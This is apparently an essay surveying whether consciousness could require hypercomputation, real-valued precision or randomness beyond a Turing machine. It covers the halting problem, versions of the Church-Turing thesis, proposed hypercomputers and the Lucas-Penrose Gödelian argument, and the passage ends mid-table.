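# Hypercomputation, Real Numbers and Quantum Randomness: Could Consciousness Need What a Turing Machine Cannot Simulate?

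## Turing machines, simulation and minds that do not depend on their material

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. On this view, a brain is conscious because of how it processes information, and anything that processed information in the same way would be conscious too, whether it was made of neurons, transistors or water valves. People who hold this view usually also assume that a Turing machine could simulate the computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules, step by step, on an unlimited tape of symbols. But a mind might need a function that no Turing machine computes, physical quantities with infinitely many exact digits, true randomness, or constant interaction with its surroundings. If so, an ordinary digital computer might be unable to support a mind, however fast the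 computer or clever the program.

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the feeling of a scraped knee, the visual experience of colour and the taste of chocolate. Phenomenal consciousness is different from intelligence and from the ability to talk about oneself.

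Functionalists tend to like their view partly because it implies substrate neutrality, the claim that consciousness can occur in any material able to carry the right organisation. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, counts this among the main attractions of computational theories, since it appeals to people who worry about biological chauvinism (the prejudice that only living tissue could have a mind) and to people who hope to upload their minds to a computer. Percy also cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which functionalism was the most popular account of consciousness, and a 2022 survey by Francken and colleagues in which 67% of respondents thought that machines could become conscious. Neither survey measures support for computational functionalism, since the 2020 survey did not offer computationalism as an option and people can believe in conscious machines for other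 reasons.

Neutrality by itself does not specify which materials are "able to carry the right organisation". The usual answer, based on the theory of computation, is that nearly all of them are, given enough engineering.

### One machine for every program

Alan Turing described his machine before electronic computers existed, as a model of a person calculating by rote. The machine in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change to another state.

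A Turing machine can add one to a binary number with three rules. It starts on the rightmost digit, in a state we can call *carry*.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose a machine that adds one starts with 1011 on its tape, which is eleven in binary. It scans the final 1, changes it to 0 and steps left, then does the same with the next 1. When it reaches a 0, it changes it to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The machine can do this without understanding what a number is. Turing's first example never stops. It has four states, in which it prints 0, skips a square, prints 1, skips a square and returns to the first state, so it prints 010101… on alternate squares.

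A function is Turing-computable if a single Turing machine can calculate its value for any input in a finite number of steps. Adding one is Turing-computable, as is every function that ordinary software computes.

A machine's rules form a finite table, which one can write as a string of symbols and treat as data. Turing devised a code that turns the table of the 010101… machine into a number 47 digits long. He then described a universal machine, which reads any other machine's coded table from its own tape and reproduces that machine's behaviour. It keeps a record of the other machine's state and tape, searches the coded table for the rule that applies, writes out the next record, and repeats. A single device with a fixed set of rules can therefore run every program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the universal machine is a bare-bones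 logical model of almost every modern digital computer.

A universal machine can be built from many different materials. A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, which is 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build every other logical operation from NAND gates alone, and adding memory gives a computer that is universal except that its memory is finite. The gates can be made from transistors or, if speed doesn't matter, from water in pipes. So if consciousness depends only on computation, and a Turing machine can perform that computation, then any universal machine with enough memory can perform it too, and many kinds of physical system could house a mind.

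That argument depends on both "ifs", though the second gets less attention. Percy states it explicitly and considers only algorithms that a Turing machine could in principle simulate in discrete, distinguishable steps. Without some such restriction, we cannot use universality to determine which materials would suffice.

### A question that no Turing machine can settle

A machine that can run every program still cannot compute every function. Some programs stop, as the adding machine does, and others run for ever. The standard example of a function that no such machine can compute is the halting problem, which is to work out in finitely many steps, given any program and any input, whether the program ever stops on that input. Running the program doesn't solve the problem, because if it hasn't stopped yet, waiting longer may never show whether it will.

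Suppose that some Turing machine *H* did solve the problem. Given the code of a program *p* and an input *x*, *H* would always stop, with the output "yes" if *p* halts on *x* and "no" if it does not. Using *H* as a component, one could then build a machine *D* that takes the code of a single program *p* and does the following:

1. It runs *H* on the pair (*p*, *p*), to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own code. (This is a legitimate input, because a code is only a string of symbols.)
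2. If the output is "yes", *D* enters an endless loop.
3. If the output is "no", *D* stops.

*D* is itself a Turing machine, so it has a code, *d*. Now run *D* on *d*. If *D* halts on *d*, then *H* outputs "yes" for the pair (*d*, *d*), and so *D* loops. If *D* does not halt on *d*, then *H* outputs "no", and so *D* halts. In short,

*D* halts on *d* if and only if *D* does not halt on *d*,

which is impossible. Everything in the construction of *D* was routine apart from the supposition that *H* exists. So *H* does not exist.

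Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be pictured as a grid, with every program listed down the side and every program's code along the top in the same order. Each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's code. Given any program's code, *D* does the opposite of what that program's diagonal cell records. *D* therefore differs from every row, although the grid was supposed to contain every program.

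The halting problem is often attributed to Turing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits its formulation to Martin Davis in the early 1950s. Turing proved a related result, that no machine can test whether any given machine will go on printing digits for ever. If such a tester existed, it could be built into a machine that works through the codes of all machines in order and prints the first digit of the first never-ending sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on. This machine would eventually reach its own code and get stuck, because to work out its next digit it would already need to have worked out that same digit.

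The theorem shows that no single Turing machine can compute the halting function correctly in every case. The function is still well defined, because each program either stops on a given input or does not, and for many programs one can prove which. Since the theorem covers only Turing machines, it does not settle whether another kind of device, or a brain, could compute the halting function.

### Three theses under one name

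An argument from Turing machines to brains requires a further claim about what Turing machines can compute or simulate. Writers cite "the Church–Turing thesis" for this, but the name now covers several claims of very different strength.

The original Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s, is about people. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and the thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever such a person can work out by an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an effective method as one that consists of a finite number of exact instructions and produces its result in finitely many steps if carried out without error. A person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, and it requires no insight or ingenuity.

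Turing argued for the thesis from the limits of a human clerk. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind, since among infinitely many some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. The clerk's work also breaks down into steps that each change at most one symbol, and a machine can match every such step. Turing regarded arguments of this kind as appeals to intuition, not proofs, but most logicians and mathematicians accept the conclusion, and no position in the debate about consciousness depends on doubting it.

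According to the modest physical thesis, any function that a physical computing mechanism computes is Turing-computable. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) points out that the thesis is true if and only if hypercomputers, machines that compute functions which are not Turing-computable, are physically impossible. Nobody has settled whether they are. Piccinini finds little if any evidence that people could build and use one, and little reason to think that neurons have access to the exotic physics on which the known designs rely. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) defends the modest thesis.

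The bold physical thesis covers every physical process, including storms and digestion, rather than only computing devices. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each published a version in 1985. Deutsch immediately noticed that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a classical physical system, because the possible states of such a system form a continuum and those of a Turing machine do not. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) therefore weaken the thesis to the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system "to any specified degree of accuracy".

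A process is Turing-simulable if a Turing machine can reproduce its behaviour either exactly or to a good enough approximation. "Good enough" needs a standard because, as Piccinini observes, anything approximates anything if approximations can be arbitrarily bad. A useful standard is that, for any error bound and any finite time span set in advance, some digital simulation stays within the bound for that span.

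Copeland and Shagrir hold that, at the present stage of physics, nobody knows whether the bold thesis or the modest thesis is true. Researchers nonetheless find the physical thesis natural enough to build on. For example, Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses it to connect computer science to physics when analysing whether our universe could be a simulation.

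In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson discusses an apparent counterexample to the claim that physics is computable, a difficulty that arises when physicists put certain particles on the grid of points used in a computer simulation. He objects to the inference that physics is therefore uncomputable, since the failure of the first method tried does not show that every method would fail. However, Piccinini's wording of the bold thesis, which requires the functions themselves to be Turing-computable and not just approximable, is false if even one process is genuinely random. A good deal therefore depends on the wording, and some of the disagreement over whether brains are "computable" comes from people who have different wordings in mind.

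Copeland and Shagrir use the name "total thesis" for a stronger claim, that a Turing machine could calculate every physical aspect of the behaviour of any physical system. The universal Turing machine is a counterexample, if a machine with an endless tape counts as a physical system. A second Turing machine can imitate it step by step for as long as one likes, but no Turing machine can work out in general whether it will ever stop. A Turing machine can therefore simulate a system even when some questions about that system's long-run future have no computable answer, and a functionalist needs only the simulation.

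### The Church–Turing fallacy

Many people have found the following argument compelling. The brain is a physical mechanism that works in a lawful way. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that follows definite rules. Therefore a Turing machine can simulate the brain.

The philosopher Jack Copeland named this inference the Church–Turing fallacy. *The Broad Conception of Computation* traces it to the myth that Turing's 1936 paper set a limit on what machines of any kind can compute. Neither Turing nor Church claimed this. Their thesis applies to effective methods, so to bring the brain under it, one would first have to show that the brain is carrying out an effective method, which is most of what the argument was meant to establish.

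Piccinini finds what may be the earliest instance of this fallacy in a 1951 paper by John von Neumann, and a later one in Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a standard digital computer with enough memory and time can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". The halting function is a counterexample to this claim as stated, because it is in a clear sense rule-governed, yet no digital computer can compute it. Opponents of functionalism commit the fallacy too. John Searle, who spent much of his career denying that running a program could suffice for a mind, thought it followed trivially from Church's thesis that a digital computer could simulate the brain's operations.

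Piccinini considers repairing the argument by replacing the original thesis with either of the physical ones, but finds that neither does much to show that minds are computational. The modest thesis implies only that *if* the brain computes, it is not a hypercomputer. This leaves open whether the brain computes at all, and Piccinini takes seriously the possibility that neural activity is some other kind of process. The bold thesis does cover the brain, but it covers the stomach and the weather equally. Piccinini calls this a Pyrrhic victory, since a sense of "computational" that applies to every physical process cannot explain what is special about minds.

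The bold thesis, if true, would settle the narrower question of whether a Turing machine could simulate a brain. But whether it is true depends on the laws of physics, not on anything logicians proved in 1936. A brain may well be Turing-simulable even though the inference is a fallacy. We have to find out by studying brains and their physics.

### The same function, a different algorithm

All these theses concern which functions a system can compute or how it behaves. They don't address how the system gets from input to output, which may be what matters for consciousness.

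Campero and colleagues illustrate the difference between a function and an algorithm with two methods of sorting a list. Bubble sort runs along the list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair that is in the wrong order, and repeats until a run produces no swaps. Given 4 1 3 2, its first run leaves 1 3 2 4, its second leaves 1 2 3 4, and its third makes no swaps. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two items at the front. It turns 4 1 and 3 2 into 1 4 and 2 3, then combines them into 1 2 3 4. The two methods compute the same function because they produce the same sorted list from any given input. They are different algorithms because they go through different intermediate states, and they can also differ greatly in the number of comparisons they make. On a list of a thousand items, bubble sort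 may need about half a million comparisons and merge sort fewer than ten thousand.

"The right computation" could therefore mean the right function or the right algorithm, and Campero and colleagues find both readings in the literature. Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its conversation fits the first reading. David Chalmers, Piccinini and others use the second, under which two systems could answer every question identically even if only one of them ran the algorithm that matters.

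The second reading weakens the argument from universality. A universal machine can compute any Turing-computable function, but Copeland and Shagrir stress that its algorithm may be very different from the one it simulates. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all change at the same instant according to the states of their neighbours. A Turing machine alters one square at a time, so it can compute every generation of the grid but not by the same steps. Whether it then has the same organisation or only represents it is the issue of simulation versus implementation, which matters most for theories that say consciousness needs analog processing.

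Campero and colleagues note that one can believe the right computation suffices for consciousness and still deny that any digital computer could be conscious, if one thinks the right computation is analog. So a challenge to Turing-simulability need not challenge functionalism, though it may change what functionalism implies about digital computers.

Four features might escape simulation by a Turing machine: functions that are not Turing-computable, exact real numbers, true randomness, and continuous interaction with the world. We can ask whether a digital machine could approximate each one as closely as we like, whether brains have it or use it, and what a theory would give up by requiring it for consciousness. A theorist who makes consciousness depend on one of these features can no longer rely on universality to show that almost any material could support a mind, and it is not obvious how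 much substrate neutrality would be left.

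## Hypercomputation: machines that would compute the uncomputable

Hypercomputation means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute, such as the halting function. Each Turing machine is a finite table of rules, so one could put all Turing machines in a single numbered list. No such list could contain every function from whole numbers to whole numbers, so almost all of these functions are uncomputable by Turing machines. It is hard to find a physical process that would produce the values of even one uncomputable function.

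A hypercomputer has to be right about infinitely many inputs, because an ordinary machine can be right about any finite set of them. Any single program either halts or doesn't, so a machine that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be correct about whether it halts. A table of stored answers can do the same for a million programs. People also have to be able to use a hypercomputer. According to Piccinini and Maley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this means that an observer must be able to choose the input, read the input and output without error, and repeat the run, and that some rule independent of the device must fix which output is correct. A machine that exists only on paper can meet these conditions. To refute the modest physical thesis, it would also have to be possible to build and keep working until it finished.

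### Turing's oracle

In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing added an oracle to his 1936 machine. An oracle is a black box that returns the values of a function no Turing machine can compute. Copeland's *Accelerating Turing Machines* (2002) describes how the combined machine works. The machine follows its table of rules as usual, but the table may also contain an instruction to consult the oracle. The machine marks off a stretch of tape with two reserved symbols, and in one step the oracle replaces whatever lies between them with the answer. For example, if the marked stretch holds a program's code and an input, the answer might be 1 if the program halts on that input and 0 if it never halts.

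The diagonal argument that ruled out *H* does not rule out this machine. That argument worked because *D* was a Turing machine, so *H* had to give the correct answer for *D*. The oracle only has to give correct answers for Turing machines, and a *D* with an oracle inside it is not one. Copeland goes through the construction and finds that the new *D* halts, without contradiction. The argument does show that no machine with this oracle can compute the halting function for machines with this oracle. A stronger oracle could, but machines with that oracle would have a halting function that they could not compute, and so on without end.

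Turing wrote only that an oracle works by "unspecified means". Copeland and Diane Proudfoot later suggested a means, which Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges recounts in *My Publications*. Suppose the exact size of an electric charge, written in binary, happened to list the answers to every halting question. One could then find any answer by measuring the charge to enough digits. This requires somebody to prepare or measure an uncomputable quantity with unlimited precision, and Piccinini and Maley find no evidence that anyone could do either. Copeland nonetheless takes seriously what he calls wide mechanism, the idea that the brain is some kind of oracle machine.

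### A machine that keeps doubling its speed

An accelerating Turing machine has the same kind of rules and tape as any other Turing machine, and no oracle, but each step takes half as long as the one before. Bertrand Russell described this pattern in a 1914 lecture. When the philosopher Alice Ambrose later argued that running through all the digits of π was logically impossible, Russell answered that it was only "medically impossible".

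If the first step takes one second, the first *n* steps take

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds,

which is always less than two. To find out whether a program halts, one proceeds as follows:

1. Write the program's code and its input on the tape of an accelerating universal machine, and attach a hooter that sounds if the simulated program stops.
2. Start the machine and wait two seconds.
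3. If the hooter has sounded, the program halts. If it has not, the program never halts.

This machine completes every step the program will ever take within two seconds, so if it has given no signal by then, the answer is "no". On an ordinary computer, the lack of a signal would leave the question open.

According to Copeland, an accelerating Turing machine that solves the halting problem does not contradict the halting theorem, because the theorem concerns machines that stop once they have produced the answer. When the simulated program runs for ever, the accelerating machine never reaches an instruction to stop, so the user needs a clock to know when the absence of output means that the program never halts. In a later paper, *Do accelerating turing machines compute the uncomputable?*, Copeland and Shagrir (2011) argue that the answer depends on what one means by "accelerating Turing machine",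 by "computation" and even by "Turing machine".

Some philosophers thought the idea of finishing infinitely many acts was incoherent. In 1954 James Thomson imagined a lamp whose button someone presses after one minute, again after another half-minute, and so on, with each wait half as long as the last. It seems that the lamp can be neither on nor off at two minutes, because each press is followed by another that reverses it. Paul Benacerraf replied that the instructions fix the lamp's state only at moments before two minutes, so the lamp could be either on or off at two minutes without contradicting them. Thomson came to agree and called his original argument "worthless".

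The accelerating machine is physically possible only if there is no shortest possible step. Step 62 would have to finish in about the time light takes to cross an atom, with infinitely many steps still to go. E. B. Davies showed in 2001 that a machine in a Newtonian world could achieve something similar by building a smaller, faster copy of itself, which would build a smaller, faster copy in turn. But he also pointed out that matter in our universe consists of atoms and obeys quantum mechanics, which makes such a series impossible.

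Even infinite speed would not be enough to make a machine a hypercomputer. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many possible configurations, and once it repeats one it loops for ever. An ordinary computer with more memory could detect the repetition and report that the machine never halts. Acceleration therefore extends what a machine can compute only if its memory is also unlimited, so a brain that thought infinitely fast but had finite memory would still not be a hypercomputer.

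### Endless time near a black hole

General relativity suggests a way to complete infinitely many steps without speeding any of them up. Two clocks that part and meet again can record different amounts of time, and in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime the difference can be infinite. In the 1990s Mark Hogarth, developing an idea of Itamar Pitowsky's, described how to compute in such a spacetime. A computer and an observer start from the same place. The computer follows a path that lasts forever, while the observer takes another path and, after a finite time, reaches a point from which the computer's entire history lies in the past. The computer simulates a program and sends the observer a signal if the program halts. If the observer reaches that point without receiving a signal, they know that the program never halts.

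The method works for any yes-or-no problem for which an ordinary machine can eventually confirm one of the two answers. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* gives the halting problem and the decision problem for first-order logic as examples. The computer could also look for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. As *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) points out, an observer who received its signal would know that the axioms were inconsistent.

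This machine needs a region of spacetime with the right shape and a computer that never fails. Nobody knows whether our universe contains such a region. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002), proposed the region around a huge rotating black hole, and astronomers have good evidence that such black holes exist. However, *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* proves that Malament–Hogarth spacetimes lack global hyperbolicity, which roughly means that the complete state of the universe at one time does not determine everything that happens at other times. Many physicists suspect that realistic matter never produces such a spacetime.

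Even if the spacetime is suitable, the computer is a problem. Tim Button observed in 2009 that a machine which needs unlimited matter and runs for an infinite time will malfunction with probability 1. If no signal arrived, the observer could not tell whether the program never halts or the computer broke. In any case, this process could not take place inside a brain.

### Kieu's quantum procedure

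Ordinary quantum computers can be much faster than classical ones at some tasks, but they compute no function that a Turing machine can't. The physicist Tien Kieu claimed that a different kind of quantum device could do more. Its target was Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, *x*² = 2*y*² + 1 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 2, while *x*² + 1 = 3*y* has none. It is a theorem that no Turing machine can decide every case. In *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem*, Kieu proposed a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

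1. Move every term to one side, so that the equation has the form *P* = 0, and consider *P*². This is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the equation has a solution.
2. Design a quantum system whose possible energies are the values of *P*² at every combination of non-negative whole numbers. Its lowest-energy state, the ground state, has energy zero if and only if the equation has a solution in those numbers.
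3. Put a simpler system into its ground state and change it slowly into the designed system. By the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, a slow enough change leaves the system in its ground state.
4. Measure which numbers the final state corresponds to and try them in the equation. If the ground state's numbers fail, no others will work.

The difficulty is knowing whether the change was slow enough. If it was too fast, the system may have ended in a higher-energy state, whose numbers could fail to solve the equation even though a solution exists. The experimenter can repeat the run more slowly, but has to know when to stop. *Hypercomputation* (2012) explains that this requires a way to recognise the ground state without already knowing how long the run should take. Kieu offered a criterion, proved it for systems with two states, and argued that it extends to the infinitely many states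 the procedure needs. Hodges objected in *Can quantum computing solve classically unsolvable problems?* that the procedure depends on an unproved result much stronger than the adiabatic theorem, and Warren Smith published three counterexamples.

Precision is a problem too. Suppose the apparatus gets the coefficient of *x* wrong by one part in a billion. When *x* reaches a billion, *P* is off by one unit, which is enough to hide a solution or produce a false one. No finite precision is enough for every value of *x*.

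Kieu contested the criticism in *Reply to Andrew Hodges*, and *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) still treated the dispute as open. Piccinini and Maley conclude that the scheme does not appear workable. No Turing machine can recognise when the system has reached the solution, so operating Kieu's hypercomputer would already require a hypercomputer.

### Did somebody put the answer in?

Martin Davis, a logician who helped to prove that no Turing machine can solve Hilbert's tenth problem, became the best-known critic of this research. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* and an earlier essay, he argues that the proposed machines output uncomputable values only because somebody put them in. In the case of the electric charge, uncountably many values are possible, and someone would have to pick one whose digits encode the halting function. The same goes for neural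 networks whose connection strengths are uncomputable real numbers.

Copeland had already described a machine that avoids this objection, the accelerating machine, whose only inputs are a program's code and data, written as ordinary finite strings. The black-hole computer also needs only these, and Kieu's procedure starts from an ordinary equation. Davis's argument is decisive against devices that store the answers, but it does not apply to devices that would work them out in infinitely many steps. Those devices need something nobody has, such as unlimited speed or a computer that never breaks. Copeland thinks that nothing we know rules such machines out, which is a much weaker claim than saying they could exist in our universe.

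Davis left open whether hypercomputers are possible. In a mailing-list post, *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, Davis (2004) recalled asking in 1958 how we could ever rule out being handed a device that computes a noncomputable function. But he held that Turing's model covers every device built on the laws of physics as we understand them, so the burden of proof lies heavily on those who claim otherwise. He thought it would take an "astounding" development to shift that burden, and gave the black-hole proposal as an example of what one might be like.

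The philosopher Toby Ord compared the situation with hypercomputation to that of geometry before general relativity, when people had no good reason to reject a non-Euclidean universe. The comparison is fair as far as possibility goes. But general relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newtonian gravity could not, and physicists have no similar anomaly that hypercomputation would explain.

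### How could anyone tell?

If a box correctly answered a million halting questions, a Turing machine with those answers stored in a table would have done just as well. The same is true of any finite record of inputs and outputs. Davis concluded that we could hardly be sure that an alleged hypercomputer really was one.

Even checking the million answers would be difficult. One can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, but confirming that it never halts requires a proof, and there may be no proof that anyone can find.

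The argument also applies to brains. A person makes a finite number of distinguishable responses in a lifetime, so some Turing machine would match all of them, although nobody could say in advance which one. If brains did hypercompute, behaviour alone would never reveal it.

Ord thought that this was a serious problem but that Davis had misdiagnosed it. A pocket calculator has also produced only finitely many outputs, and we trust it even though these are consistent with infinitely many functions besides addition, including uncomputable ones. Ord (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, said the difference is that we can trace an ordinary computer's steps by hand but not a hypercomputer's.

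The obvious remedy is a physical theory. Understanding a calculator's circuits gives us reason to believe that it adds, and a well-confirmed theory might likewise give us reason to believe that a device of a certain design computes the halting function. In *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*, the philosopher Tennant (2004) allowed for such an argument, based on general principles and the device's design and behaviour, but wanted its defenders to explain what it could look like. Without such an explanation, Tennant preferred to say that there is no fact of the matter about whether a device hypercomputes.

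The remedy works in principle. All our physical theories rest on finitely many observations of limited precision, and we still have good reason to believe some of them. If we refused to infer anything about hypercomputers beyond what we have observed, we would have to do the same for calculators.

But we could rely on a theory to show that a machine is a hypercomputer only if the theory were right under conditions far beyond any test. An engineer needs circuit theory to hold only at speeds and voltages like those already measured. The accelerating machine would work only if its theory held at every speed, and the charged capacitor only if its theory held at every decimal place. A small deviation beyond the range of our instruments would be consistent with all our evidence and still ruin the machine. Newtonian mechanics, for example, was for two centuries about as well confirmed as a theory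 can be. It permits Davies's shrinking machines, but it fails at exactly the small scales where they would have to work.

Tennant's further step, from "we could not know" to "there is no fact", depends on a general view about truth that many philosophers reject. Ord and Davis agreed that hypercomputers could exist even if nobody could identify one. Davis added that this would make them much less useful. Usefulness does not matter for consciousness, however, because a brain could in principle depend on an uncomputable process even if nobody could use that process to answer halting questions.

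We would need evidence about how brains work to have a reason to believe that, because behaviour could not provide one. Miłkowski (2012), in *Is the mind a Turing machine?*, uses Jerry Fodor's distinction between a simulation that only gives the same outputs as its target and one that also works in the same way. Miłkowski thinks the known models show that hypercomputation isn't absurd, but not that the mind hypercomputes, and he observes that cognitive science has no real hypercomputational explanations. Some cognitive science models require implausible amounts of computation, but their designers didn't intend this, and Miłkowski calls it a bug.

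### Bringsjord's hypercomputing minds

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, has argued in several ways that human minds hypercompute. One of his arguments is that people can tell which stories are interesting, although no algorithm can. Miłkowski regards this as an argument from ignorance, since failing to find an algorithm doesn't show that none exists.

Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas offered a more formal argument in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004). They argue that it is logically impossible for a Turing machine to solve the halting problem, but logically possible for a person, because we can imagine a person who carries out infinitely many steps in a finite time. They conclude that persons have a property that Turing machines lack, and so are not Turing machines. But they find this difference only because they let the person speed up and not the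 machine. If we let a Turing machine speed up in the same way, we get Copeland's accelerating machine, whose user can also read off the answer after two seconds. If we don't let the person speed up, we have no reason to think that the person could solve the problem.

Bringsjord and colleagues give a further argument in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2006), based on the busy beaver function, Σ. Σ(*n*) is the largest number of 1s left on the tape by any Turing machine that has *n* states, writes only 1s and blanks, starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. The first five values are 1, 4, 6, 13 and 4,098. The mathematician Tibor Radó proved in 1962 that no Turing machine computes Σ for every *n*. Bringsjord and colleagues start from the logician Kurt Gödel's remark that the mind has a power "converging to infinity". In outline, they argue that people have worked out Σ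 for one size of machine after another, and that if people can find Σ(*n*), they can in time find Σ(*n* + 1). If so, people could eventually reach every value, whereas any Turing machine must fail for some *n*. They intended the argument to be "formidable, not conclusive".

The main objection is that nothing supports the step from each *n* to the next. For any finite list of values, whether five or five hundred, some Turing machine produces them all. There is also a reason to think the step fails. Suppose that people prove every value they establish from one fixed list of axioms with no false consequences. A Turing machine could print out all the proofs from those axioms until it came to a proof of the value of Σ(*n*). If there were such a proof for every *n*, this machine would compute Σ, which is impossible. So for some *n* the axioms do not prove the value of Σ(*n*), and people can establish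 it only by adding new axioms that are also true.

Bringsjord's argument therefore works only if people can go on finding true new axioms forever, in a way that no algorithm could reproduce. Someone who thinks that minds are computable will deny that people can do this, and the argument gives no independent reason to think otherwise. In *Will AI Succeed?*, written for a debate with Bringsjord, Rapaport (2022) points out that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. The most famous attempt is Roger Penrose's, which relies on Gödel's theorem about the limits of fixed lists of axioms.

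## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem to non-computable physics in the brain

Roger Penrose, a mathematician who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on black holes, set out this argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Unlike Bringsjord, Penrose also proposes which part of the brain does the uncomputable work. The case has four links:

1. Human mathematicians can establish truths in a way that no Turing machine could match.
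2. Mathematicians are physical, so some physical process in their brains is not computable.
3. That process is the collapse of quantum superpositions under the influence of gravity.
4. The collapse happens in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons, and it gives rise to consciousness.

In a reply to critics, Penrose (1996) said that physics supports the later steps in his argument independently of the argument from logic. That is fair for gravity and collapse. But the main reason to think that anything in the brain is non-computable is his claim about mathematicians. If that claim fails, the rest is a quantum theory of the brain that no longer challenges the idea that a Turing machine could simulate it.

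### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough for a machine to check whether something is a proof. The standard system for whole-number arithmetic is Peano arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G(*F*) that is true exactly when *F* has no proof of it. If *F* proved G(*F*), it could also prove by calculation that this proof exists, and hence that G(*F*) is false, so *F* would be inconsistent. A consistent *F* therefore has no proof of G(*F*), which means that G(*F*) is true. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent *F* cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

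Penrose prefers a version of the argument that uses programs, which Feferman restates in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). Every program has a number, and *A* is a reliable but possibly incomplete test for whether a program runs for ever. Given a program's number *q* and an input *n*, *A* stops only if program *q* never stops on *n*.

1. Running *A* on the pair (*n*, *n*) is a calculation with a single input, *n*, so some program on the list carries it out. Call its number *k*.
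2. Program *k* running on input *k* is therefore the same calculation as *A* running on (*k*, *k*).
3. If that calculation stopped, *A* would have stopped on a program that does stop, and *A* would not be reliable. So it never stops.
4. Program *k* therefore runs for ever on input *k*, and *A* never detects this.

Anyone who knows that *A* is reliable can follow these steps and learn something that *A* misses.

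### Do we know that our own reasoning is sound?

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known early argument from Gödel's theorem against mechanical minds in 1961, and Penrose revived it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some Turing machine could produce exactly the mathematical statements that human mathematicians can establish. Its output corresponds to a formal system *F*.
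2. Human mathematical reasoning is sound, so *F* is consistent.
3. We can see that *F* is consistent.
4. So we can see that G(*F*) is true.
5. *F* cannot prove G(*F*), so we can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The third premise is the weak one. In 1960, responding to an earlier argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The system itself can prove that conditional, as *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018) also points out. People can establish the Gödel sentence, which the system cannot prove, only if they know that the system is consistent.

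It can be very hard to know whether a formal system is consistent. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. Levent Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, November 2026), so the example now needs a different open problem, but the general point is unaffected. Anyone who could tell whether each formal system is consistent would have an oracle for the halting problem, and the argument cannot start by assuming that people have one.

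Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Suppose a machine produces everything that an idealised human mathematician could prove, and that all of it is true. Then the machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it, and so neither can any human. So either no machine matches the mathematical mind, or there are mathematical truths that people can never establish. Gödel believed the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. Even this disjunction has critics, and Avron (2020) lists several of them.

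Koellner formalises the reasoning in a theory of truth, machine provability and what an idealised mind can prove. Its assumptions favour Penrose. For example, the idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, even those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Within this theory, William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson proved the following.

| Claim about the idealised mathematical mind | Consistent with the theory? |
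|---|---|
| Some Turing machine has the same mathematical output as the mind | Yes (Reinhardt) |
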